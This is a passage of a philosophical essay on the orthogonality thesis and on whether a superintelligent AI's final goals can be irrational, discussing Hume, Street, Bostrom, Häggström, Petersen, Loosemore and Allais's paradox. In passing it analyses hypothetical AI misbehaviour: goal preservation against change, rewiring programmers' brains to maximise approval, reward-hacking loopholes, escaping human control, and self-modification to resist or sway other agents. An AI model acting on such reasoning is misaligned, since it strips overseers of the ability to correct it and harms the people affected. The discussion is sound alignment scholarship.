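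The post also points out a gap in Heuer's logic. Even if all reasons come from desires, some desires may not provide reasons, just as all milk may come from cows without every cow giving milk. A Humean could therefore accept that Radio Man has a desire but no reason. This is consistent with the definition of Humeanism that Heuer uses, but the Humean would then have to explain why some desires don't provide reasons. If the explanation is that the objects of those desires are worthless, the Humean has given up much of Hume's position.

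According to Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), Elizabeth Anscombe holds that we can make sense of someone wanting a thing only if we know in what respect he sees it as desirable. Her example is a man who wants a saucer of mud. If he thinks the mud will cure his rash, his want makes sense even if he is wrong about the mud, because health really is a form of good. But if he says that he sees nothing good in the mud and just wants it, we can't make sense of his want. Anscombe therefore rejects the claim that anything at all can be the object of a desire.

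Her condition may be too strict for humans. People who step over the cracks in a pavement often can't say what is good about it, but we don't find them baffling. She could reply that they are playing a game and that play is a form of good. But the more kinds of good she accepts, the fewer wants her condition excludes.

Rawls's grass counter is often mentioned alongside these cases, but Rawls drew the opposite conclusion from the example. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says that we would first try other explanations, such as that the man acquired an aversion to people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. But if he really enjoys only this, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that counting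 grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life would centre on it.

Rawls believed that people generally prefer activities that use more of their abilities, which he called the Aristotelian Principle. He meant the grass counter to show that his definition of a person's good would hold even if this principle were false, not to argue with Hume. Other philosophers have used the example to show that getting what you want doesn't always make your life go better. Those who feel that the man is wasting his life will find Rawls's verdict hard to accept.

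The grass counter enjoys counting. Pleasure is an obvious form of good, so Anscombe can make sense of him, and he has a real desire by the blog post's definition. Radio Man gets nothing from his radios. He is probably the better model for Bostrom's imagined machine, which counts the grains of sand on Boracay, unless that machine enjoys counting.

### Wrong goals and unintelligible ones

Parfit's man and the man who wants mud can be criticized for different reasons. We know exactly what Parfit's man wants, and could book his operations accordingly. We could also argue with him by pointing out that the pain will hurt as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. If we call him irrational, we mean that his preference is contrary to reason.

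Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud but sees nothing good about having one. The complaint against him is that he hasn't described an intelligible goal. We don't know whether any mud would do, whether he needs to hold it or only own it, or whether he would mind if it dried out. He may be able to answer these questions, but if he says nothing more, we have little idea what his wanting amounts to.

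The word "nonsensical" fits that complaint better than it fits a goal that is contrary to reason. We have to understand the claim that the moon is made of cheese to know that it is false, so the claim isn't nonsense. Likewise, we have to understand a goal before we can say that it conflicts with reason. When people meet a goal that seems nonsensical, they usually ask what it is for, and a good answer removes the complaint. Rawls asks such a question when he wonders whether the grass counter is avoiding company. No such answer is available for Parfit's man, because Parfit stipulates that there is no further reason for the man's indifference.

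Calling a goal nonsensical in this sense is also a weaker claim about the agent than calling it contrary to reason. The engineer can say that she can't make sense of the AI's goal and admit that the fault may be hers. If she calls the goal contrary to reason, she is claiming to know what reason requires, and the AI may know that better than she does.

But on this reading, fewer of the goals that people imagine for machines are nonsensical. The builders of a paperclip maximizer could state exactly what would satisfy it, including how bent a wire must be to count as a paperclip, and predict what it would trade for another thousand paperclips. They still couldn't say what it finds desirable about paperclips, which is what Anscombe wanted to know. In humans, these two kinds of knowledge usually go together, because we learn what would satisfy someone by learning what attracts her. But an engineer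 can specify a machine's objective precisely without anything being attractive about it.

We understand such a machine's goal well enough to plan around it, so calling it unintelligible, as Anscombe's followers could, seems to stretch the word. It is clearer to say that the goal is intelligible but nobody can see any point in it. Anyone who still thinks the goal irrational has to show that it is contrary to reason, as Parfit tried to do for indifference to pain on future Tuesdays.

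### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street denies that Parfit succeeded. In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she defends what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. She asks us to imagine them in vivid detail and see whether they still seem irrational.

Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways to understand Parfit's man. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, to avoid some lesser pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday begins, he cares about his pain again and tries to cancel. He is almost like two people in conflict over one body. Monday's decision may then bother us because it imposes agony on someone who objects to it, which sounds more like a moral wrong than a failure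 of reason.

In the other case, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Because of some strange evolutionary history, his feelings go through a regular cycle, with one phase falling on Tuesdays. In that phase he feels pain with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might feel the heat of burning coals. The pain doesn't distress him, so he has no reason to dread it beforehand or regret it later. Described this way, he hardly seems irrational.

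Chappell replies that Indy doesn't fit Parfit's example, which needs someone who would feel the same pain in the same way on any day and who dismisses it only because the day is called Tuesday. Indy cares about how pain feels, and it feels different to him on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it was Tuesday.

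Chappell proposes a choice to test whether Indy is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays or only detaches himself from the pain. Indy can suffer intensely on Tuesday, while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sane but not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to it, but he no longer seems reasonable.

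This shows that we can't use Indy to defend a man who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such. It doesn't prove that such a man is irrational, because Chappell ultimately relies on how the man strikes us. Street's wider view gives a reason to distrust that reaction. As a constructivist, she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. On her view, if the man is fully coherent, nothing he values implies that he should avoid agony next Tuesday, and we find him mad because our own values do imply it.

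Another blog post that welcomes her view, exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), connects this with evolution. Natural selection gave humans their basic values, and it could have given them others. Reasons for action follow from those values. If someone asks why humans should start from these values and not others, exapologist answers, "that's just how we're made".

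Constructivism has an uncomfortable consequence. On Street's view, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people for fun seems to have reason to torture them. According to Angra Mainyu, a reader commenting on exapologist's post, Street responds by setting aside our sense of what counts as a *moral* reason, because that may differ from what someone has reason to do overall. Caligula's torture can be monstrous even if he has no reason to stop.

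Angra Mainyu thinks that aliens who hunted humans for sport would plausibly not be morally good, whatever anyone valued. If so, and if Street is right about reasons, then some moral truths don't depend on anyone's values, but an agent can recognise them and still have no reason to act on them. Angra Mainyu isn't sure whether this is a problem for Street or a useful discovery. It would be useful to the engineer, because she could call an AI's goal cruel without having to show that it was irrational.

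### The realist's reply

Realists about reasons disagree with Street. They think that what agony is like gives anyone who will undergo it a reason to avoid it, whatever that person wants. They agree that nothing the Tuesday man values gives him this reason, but they think this is what is wrong with his values. They add that most of us dislike the prospect of agony because of what agony is like, and that this dislike is not why we think agony is bad.

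Street could ask what makes a realist's sense of "bad" the right one. In 2006 she considered communities whose words for "good" pick out different properties from ours, and she denied that anything independent of everyone's values could settle whose sense was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) supports the philosopher Timothy Williamson's 2025 answer that two such communities may not be disagreeing, and that each may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Speakers determine which property their word stands for, but not whether something has that property.

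This seems right about truth, but it leaves much of Street's challenge unanswered. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer uses "good" to mean "containing many paperclips". When it calls a warehouse full of them good, what it says is true regardless of what it wants. Our reply that the warehouse does nobody any good may also be true. Neither truth shows which kind of good an agent should pursue. To say that the maximizer's goal is contrary to reason, a realist has to claim that there are also facts about what to pursue, and that the maximizer gets them wrong. The Tuesday man is the best evidence for such facts, because it is so hard to believe that he is making no mistake.

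### Judging a mind above the human level

If the realist is right, the same standard applies to the engineer, the Tuesday man and a superintelligence, regardless of their intelligence. But the engineer may misjudge what the reasons are, and she is more likely to do so with some goals than with others. To fault the Tuesday man, she needs to find only one reason that he ignores, and the fact that he cares about pain on Wednesdays goes most of the way to showing that he has a reason to care about it on Tuesdays. She can fault the wish for a silent hall only if she knows that there is no reason at all for it, and a mind that understands more than she does may know of one. She can therefore be more confident in condemning an arbitrary exception than in condemning a goal that merely looks pointless to her.

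Even her judgement about exceptions may be wrong. A superintelligence might think caring less about past pain is as arbitrary as caring less about pain on Tuesdays. On a realist view, it could be right, in which case the preference of the human in the hospital bed would be irrational.

An agent can also misjudge reasons. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. Even so, he allows that an agent could plan flawlessly while lacking some faculty needed to understand those facts. Whether more intelligent agents are more likely to have that faculty is a separate question.

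If Hume is right, the engineer could be mistaken about what the AI wants or believes, but neither she nor the AI could be mistaken about whether its final goal is rational, because there is no further fact to be mistaken about. On Street's version, the AI has reasons of its own, which follow from whatever values its training left it with. The engineer could argue it out of silence only by showing that silence conflicted with something else it valued. She could still switch it off, for reasons that come from her own values and don't depend on the AI being irrational.

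Those who follow Anscombe think that wanting something requires seeing some good in it, so some supposed wants could not be wants in any agent. If the factory's AI sees no more good in stopping the line than Radio Man sees in turning on radios, they would say that it doesn't want silence and so has no irrational goal. That is plausible if the AI works like a timer, but much less so if it also reschedules deliveries to keep lorries away at two, orders sound insulation and persuades the night watchman to wear soft shoes. Refusing to call silence its goal would then make its behaviour harder to describe and would not change what the AI does.

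They also have to say which forms of good count. If only the forms humans recognise count, an AI pursuing a value that no human had thought of would not want anything in doing so, which is hard to believe. If every form counts, including those unknown to humans, the engineer can't conclude that the AI doesn't want something just because she sees nothing good in it.

The Humean definition that ties desire to pleasure avoids this difficulty because it sets no limit on what can please an agent. But if the factory's AI feels no pleasure, it has no desires on that definition. Its pursuit of output and its pursuit of silence would both be urges, and the definition would give the engineer no reason to object to one more than the other.

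## Whether greater intelligence would remove a foolish goal

The engineer may not have to prove that it is irrational for an AI to want silence in an empty hall. Her colleague suggests that if the goal is foolish, a much more intelligent AI will notice this and stop wanting silence, so she only has to wait for the next upgrade.

He could mean that no sufficiently intelligent agent can have a foolish final goal, or only that such agents rarely do. The orthogonality thesis contradicts only the first claim, because it is about which agents are possible. Much of the dispute arises because people attack or defend one claim with arguments that apply to the other.

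### Why an intelligent agent might keep its goal

Hume would say that the AI could come to believe that silence is worthless and still keep stopping the line, because beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom welcomes this support for the orthogonality thesis, but he thinks the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong and some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves.

He gives three reasons. The AI's desire for silence might be so strong that it always outweighs any motivation the new belief provides. The AI might plan superbly without ever forming the belief. Or its makers might have built it so strangely that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, in which case no belief could motivate it.

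The colleague could object to Bostrom's first reason by pointing out that people often stop wanting things once they see no point in them, so the AI's desire might not stay strong. But Bostrom needs only one possible agent whose desire stays strong. His second reason is harder to assess because it depends on how much an agent can lack and still count as highly intelligent.

Bostrom also warns against judging all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were almost identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently treated attractiveness as a fact about the women and forgot that it depends on the mind of whoever is looking. Someone who expects a superintelligence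 to find silence pointless may be making the same mistake. If realists about reasons are right, though, pointlessness, unlike attractiveness, doesn't depend on the mind of whoever is judging.

### What a critic would have to believe

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by asking what follows from denying it. He admits that exceptions like those Bostrom allows make the thesis false if taken literally, but claims that, apart from these, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

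A critic therefore has to say that there is some ordinary goal, perhaps silence, that no highly intelligent agent in the real world could have. On this view, a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with this goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. A being of unlimited intelligence that wanted silence would also fail to design such a machine, and no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong adds that, on this view, even a rich society determined to achieve silence could not act as an efficient agent with that goal, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

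This last consequence is less awkward for the critic than Armstrong suggests. If a society pursued silence only because someone had threatened to destroy it otherwise, silence would be an instrumental goal. The critic can accept that intelligent agents will serve a foolish goal under threat or for pay, and deny only that they would keep wanting it for its own sake.

Engineers could try to build a planner that takes any measure as its input and finds the plan that scores best. Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI, a design that no real computer could run but that would maximise whatever reward signal it was given. If engineers built a workable planner of this kind and had it minimise the reading on a noise meter, a critic who thinks greater intelligence would remove this goal would have to explain why, beyond some level of skill, the planner would stop planning well or stop caring about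 the meter. If he replies that a planner which never questions its measure isn't truly intelligent, he concedes that a machine could outplan every human at reducing noise, and engineers would still have to deal with that machine.

Armstrong also offers evidence from humans. Eminent scientists have ranged from the humane, like Darwin, to the vindictive, like Newton, and a few have done evil. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because even the cleverest scientist may be far below the level of intelligence at which the colleague expects foolish goals to disappear.

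### Stepping back from the game

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use the critic's point about what counts as truly intelligent to object to an argument with two premises. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first if "intelligence" means general intelligence like a human's, only greater, and the second if it means merely instrumental intelligence. But they don't think any single meaning of the word makes both premises true.

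A chess program has great instrumental intelligence but knows nothing beyond the board. To endanger anyone, it would have to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. An agent that can think beyond the board in the way a general thinks beyond a single battle should also be able to question the goal of winning. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

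Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to be able to think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, yet seem to assume that it could never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first thought but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could have both thoughts without concluding that they are true. No amount of intelligence should lead an agent to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon list the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false,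 and the agent's intelligence helps it avoid believing it. If "negative utility" instead means less pleasure or more suffering in the world, the agent may well agree. But it could still answer "Yes, but so what", because it doesn't care about pleasure or suffering.

He also considers a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would probably judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Keeping its current goal will usually produce more paperclips, so it would keep that goal. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting agents to protect their final goals from change.

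The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer rules out counterexamples to his claim, but only by definition. The owner of a paperclip-making machine would want to know which goal it has, and both could produce the same behaviour for years. Häggström accepts that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals of this kind are possible.

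Häggström also says that his argument would fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that learned it would act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave the first condition an even chance, and each later one an even chance if the earlier ones held, would give all three together a one in eight chance. For the colleague's purposes, the true morality would also have to condemn the particular goal, and a harmless hour of silence might be foolish but not morally wrong.

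Müller and Cannon consider whether the AI might see that its goal is bad but not be moved to change it. They reply that this claim would need defending, and that the case for AI risk would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That is a fair point about how to set out the argument, but it gives the engineer no reason to expect the pauses to stop. Müller and Cannon also emphasise that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection. This shows that some intelligent agents can do so, but ruling out foolish goals would require showing that all sufficiently intelligent agents must revise them.

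Häggström credits Armstrong with a possible middle position. An agent might revise its goal until it settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it could settle on only one. But there might be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, in which case greater intelligence would remove some foolish goals but not others.

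### Goals that an agent has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) doubts that a real paperclip maximizer would know exactly what it wants, as Häggström's does. A real one would have to know whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left with any paper to hold together. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the details of its own goal.

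It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If an AI corrects its idea of the goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes that the AI look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs, plans and other aims. He thinks this kind of coherence can guide the AI but is too formal to be a goal itself. Humans seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to care more about warmth and good cheer than about money, most readers think his goals have improved.

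An AI that has to work out what its goal is can still do something its makers would find absurd. According to Petersen, an AI built on one design that Bostrom favours would, roughly, assign a probability to each goal that might be the right one and choose the plan with the best average result. Suppose it is 60% confident that only usable clips count and 40% confident that anything clip-shaped does. It can make 1,000 usable clips or 10,000 microscopic ones. The usable clips count either way, so they are worth 1,000. The microscopic ones are worth 40% of 10,000, or 4,000, if a clip has the same value on both readings. The AI would therefore make microscopic clips, and would keep preferring them until it was 90% confident that only usable clips count.

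Petersen's argument needs several more steps to reach ethics. Software can split and copy itself, so the AI will see no sharp difference between a future self that carries out its plans and a separate descendant that does, and it will think of all its successors as continuing one project. Petersen adds that it should likewise treat its designers as predecessors, whose goals help to settle its own. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it will aim at useful ones. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the AI will look for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

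The step backwards, from successors to makers, is the least convincing. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to make its successors want paperclips, because that leads to more paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt its makers' goals, unless its own goal already refers to what they wanted. An argument that blurs the line between oneself and others may persuade someone who cares about her own future, but the maximizer needn't care about its future except as a way to get paperclips.

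Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard has used the example of a coherent Caligula, much like Street's, against the view that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. He also admits that a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size, might escape his argument. To prove that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, he would have to show that none can have a simple goal and that seeking coherence always leads to a sensible one. The goal of a low reading on a noise meter between two and three in the morning seems simple enough to specify exactly, so it might also escape the argument.

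Petersen's argument is stronger against the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, at least in the version where the man's preferences change at midnight and he has to plot against his later self. Bostrom expects a good planner to keep its goals from changing, and Petersen concludes that this man plans badly by Bostrom's own standard. A more intelligent version of him would therefore have a reason to get rid of the weekly change, but someone who always wants paperclips has no such conflict to resolve.

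### Knowing what the designers meant

The AI might want silence by accident. Perhaps its builders wanted to reduce wear on the machines and rewarded low noise as a sign of low wear. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that a superintelligence couldn't knowingly act on an error of this kind. In his main example, an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The programmers tell it that the plan results from a design error, and it answers that it doesn't care.

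Loosemore thinks this AI contradicts itself. It knows that its information may be out of date, that its probabilities contain errors, that it has to cut its searches short, and that abstract terms like "happiness" may not match anything clearly. Yet it treats its conclusion as beyond question. He calls the assumption behind such stories the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and predicts that an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

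Loosemore is right about an AI that wants whatever its programmers meant by happiness. Their protest is strong evidence that they didn't mean a dopamine drip, and the AI would be wrong to ignore it. But an AI might instead want a high reading on some measure of pleasure. It could learn from the protest what the programmers had in mind, if it didn't already know, but it would have no reason to think that the drip will fail to raise the reading. However much it doubts its reasoning, it can check everything again and still find that the plan works. The designers made the error when they chose the measure. Similarly, natural selection gave humans sexual desire because it leads to children, but people who know this can use contraception without contradicting themselves.

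Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. He thought critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code as instructions and reinterprets them if the programmer has made a mistake. Programmers could write extra code that checks the AI's plans against their wishes, but Yudkowsky warned that they could get this code wrong too. For example, code that made the AI maximise the programmers' satisfaction might lead it to rewire their brains.

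Loosemore finds it odd that an AI meant to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. What the AI would do depends on how they wrote the requirement to consult them. A rule never to act without asking first would forbid the rewiring, but an AI with the goal of getting as much approval as possible would have a reason to do it.

Loosemore also blames the assumption that AIs will be logical machines with one explicit goal. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints settle into balance, as he thinks they do in the human brain, and he notes that about seven billion people already have such minds. Humans show that these minds can be flexible, but Armstrong's list of human motivations includes those of serial killers and self-cannibals as well as firefighters and saints. To prove that foolish goals are impossible, Loosemore would have to show that an AI contradicts itself if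 it knows what its makers wanted but doesn't want it too. He finds a contradiction only between the AI's beliefs.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The colleague might now make the weaker claim that foolish goals are possible but rare. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, thinks people should have been asking whether they are rare. He writes that the laws of thermodynamics in principle allow someone's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but that nobody worries about it. He also doubts that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and suggests that some kinds of intelligence may suit some goals better than others. His main point is that people will build, teach and work with real AIs, and later AIs will descend from those, so real AIs won't be a random selection from all possible minds.

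Armstrong concedes much of this. He says that the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. But Goertzel's chicken doesn't show that foolish goals are unlikely, because physicists can explain why the chicken is so improbable, and nobody has a comparable calculation for the goals of future AIs. Careful training doesn't always lead to sensible behaviour either. People chose the reward that led the boat-racing program to crash round in circles for points.

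Goertzel thinks an AI that can freely modify itself will probably stop pursuing the human-friendly goals it started with, which makes it harder for him to rely on a good upbringing. He doesn't claim that foolish goals are impossible. To show that they are rare, he would need evidence about which goals training produces and how many of them survive when the AI modifies itself.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice. He traces values to the needs of living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal tests that detect harm before it kills them. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and so avoids the poison. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such need to maintain themselves. According to Heylighen,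 they have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. But because they learn from human writing, they absorb human values along with human knowledge, which helps them focus on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

Heylighen also makes a more general argument based on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts and consequences are worth considering. Even 24 considerations, each either true or false, can combine in about 16.8 million ways. He argues that an intelligence without values would be lost among so many possibilities, and that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function. If he is right, a perfect paperclip maximizer is impossible.

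An imperfect agent could still do a great deal. KataGo can't examine every possible game of Go, but it beats the best humans by concentrating on promising moves, and its training aims only at success in the game. A paperclip maker would likewise need some sense of what is relevant, so that it followed the price of steel and ignored the birds outside. Heylighen gives good reasons to think that an agent needs values of some kind, but those values needn't be human or sensible.

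Similarly, a language model might use what it has learned about human values to work out what a user means, without being motivated by them. Heylighen accepts that AIs trained by reward can exploit loopholes to score well without doing what their designers intended. To show that foolish goals are impossible, he would have to establish that an agent can't learn what is relevant to humans without also coming to want what they want.

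### Taking on an odd goal for good reasons

An agent can also change its goal because of how others will treat it, whether or not the old goal was foolish. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up a goal that most people find senseless without having found anything wrong with it.

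The same reasoning can lead an agent to adopt a goal that looks senseless. The economist Thomas Schelling and Parfit are associated with the idea that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply a similar idea to AI in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases: the AI expects to do better by its present goal if it changes that goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants.

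The factory's AI could meet all three. Suppose it wants output, and the firm that delivers its steel each night starts demanding a surcharge. The surcharge is worth 30 units of output to the factory. Refusing to pay would stop the line for an hour and lose 40, so the AI pays, and the firm asks again the next night. The AI therefore rewrites itself to hate paying surcharges far more than losing 40 units, and lets the firm inspect the change. The firm stops asking. One night a new driver who hasn't heard about the change demands the surcharge. The AI sends him away, and the line stands idle for an hour.

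An engineer who saw only that night might conclude that the AI had planned badly, because it did throw away 10 units. But the change serves the AI's old goal as long as drivers demand the surcharge on fewer than three nights in four. Miller and colleagues describe similar changes that would make an AI's promises believable or help it resist blackmail. Their oddest case is a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies and makes itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips in the universe.

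Such changes can go badly wrong, because the agent judges its next change by its new goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and to trust each other they both start to value the two products equally. Then they meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree, because the three together could make enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximizer had a good reason for each change, but it now wants to rid the world of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that when it made the first change, it should also have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal. But this would have made its new fondness for thumbtacks less flexible, and they note that such measures can affect how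 much other agents trust it.

Miller and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment. They don't dispute the weaker form, on which each combination is possible in some environment. They accept that intelligence and goals can combine freely when an AI is far more powerful than everyone around it, because it has little reason to change its goal to please them. At the other extreme, many equally matched AIs might compete so fiercely that any slight disadvantage would be fatal. Unless they cooperated to limit the competition, each would have to give up almost all of its original goal for one that helped it influence the others. Competition might therefore eliminate paperclip maximizers, but it would also eliminate AIs devoted to curing disease.

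Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to change its final goals. It might want to be the sort of agent that cares about certain things, such as compassion. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

In all these cases, the AI has a reason to acquire the goal, but that reason doesn't show that the goal is worth achieving. Nothing is good about a world without green paperclips, even by the standards the maximizer had when it decided to want one. The engineer's colleague could still defend the AI's wish for silence by suggesting that the AI adopted it to influence someone. He would then have to say who knows about the wish and what they do differently as a result. This defence fails if nobody outside the factory knows that the AI wants silence.

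## Whether a weaker reasoner can check a stronger one's reasons

The engineer's colleague might turn his prediction about intelligent agents into a definition by saying that a goal is irrational if a better reasoner would give it up. The engineer might like this because she wouldn't need her own opinion about silence, but she would have to know which better reasoner to ask and whether to believe the answer.

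### The wishes of a better-informed self

The philosopher Richard Brandt held, roughly, that a desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for going over all the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Someone who went hungry as a child might still hoard tins of food in old age. If she kept picturing her full larder and the shop across the road, her wish to hoard might fade, but her wish to see her grandchildren would probably survive.

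But a desire can also fade for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. Someone who vividly pictured digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends, but that would hardly show the wish was irrational.

Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that clear fluids would do him more good. A Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton treats the informed self as an adviser because its own needs would be different. For example, it would not need a library that the real person may have good reason to visit. Railton was explaining what is good for a person, rather than what is rational, but the colleague could judge goals in the same way.

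Both accounts start from the agent's own desires and add information. If the factory's AI already knows every fact that bears on an hour of silence, there is nothing to add, and its goal passes both tests. The colleague could avoid this result by asking what some other, wiser reasoner would want. He would then have to explain why the AI should defer to a reasoner that cares about different things.

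David Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued that there may be no single standpoint from which a fully informed self could judge. Sobel's objection concerns knowledge of what a life is like for the person living it. For example, someone might want to compare life in a secluded religious community with life in a big city. Not knowing the alternatives may be part of what the secluded life is like, and nobody can experience that while remembering the city. She could live one life, forget it and then live the other. But she would need both sets of memories back to compare them, and her verdict might depend on which came back first.

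Rosati objects that people differ in what they can appreciate. Someone with no ear for music might need a different temperament to understand what a musician's life offers. If we changed her enough to appreciate every possible life, the resulting person might have so little in common with her that it is unclear why that person's preferences should count for her.

The builders could partly test this by making 100 copies of the factory's AI software and giving each the same information in a different order. If every copy gave up the goal of silence, the colleague would have some evidence against it, though copies can share a fault, as KataGo's did. If 60 gave it up and 40 kept it, he could not use his definition to judge the goal until he could say which order was right.

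### An axiom that divided the experts

Psychologists and economists have done something similar with humans by explaining a disputed rule of rational choice to people and then watching whether they followed it.

The dispute began in Paris in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais set the American statistician Leonard Savage some choices between gambles. The best-known version can be written as a lottery with 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

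| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A person first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Many people pick A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

Savage's own theory rules out this combination. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so his sure-thing principle requires her to ignore them. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. The principle is closely related to the independence axiom, and no assignment of utilities is consistent with the combination either. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A over B means that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500), while choosing D over C means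 that it is smaller.

Savage himself broke the principle when Allais put the problem to him. He thought it over, changed his choices and concluded that he had corrected a mistake. Allais thought there had been no mistake, because a prudent person can reasonably give special weight to certainty. He also believed that studying how rational people act is one way to find out what is rational, which is close to the colleague's definition. This method requires picking out the rational people without already knowing what is rational.

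Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the principle in 1974 with 29 people. Each person made a version of Allais's choices, read an argument for the behaviour he or she had not chosen, and then chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small, and the gambles were imaginary.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 87 people followed the principle and 60 broke it. Those who had broken it read an argument for it, and 32 of them (53%) then followed it. Those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's position, and 33 of them (38%) then broke it. The switches almost cancelled out, so 61 people broke the principle the second time.

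The arguments did change how people broke it. Beforehand, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (A and D) and its opposite (B and C). Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed its opposite. Nobody had argued for B and C, and most people who had chosen them seem to have considered that choice a mistake once they saw a reason against it. The arguments for and against A and D each convinced some people.

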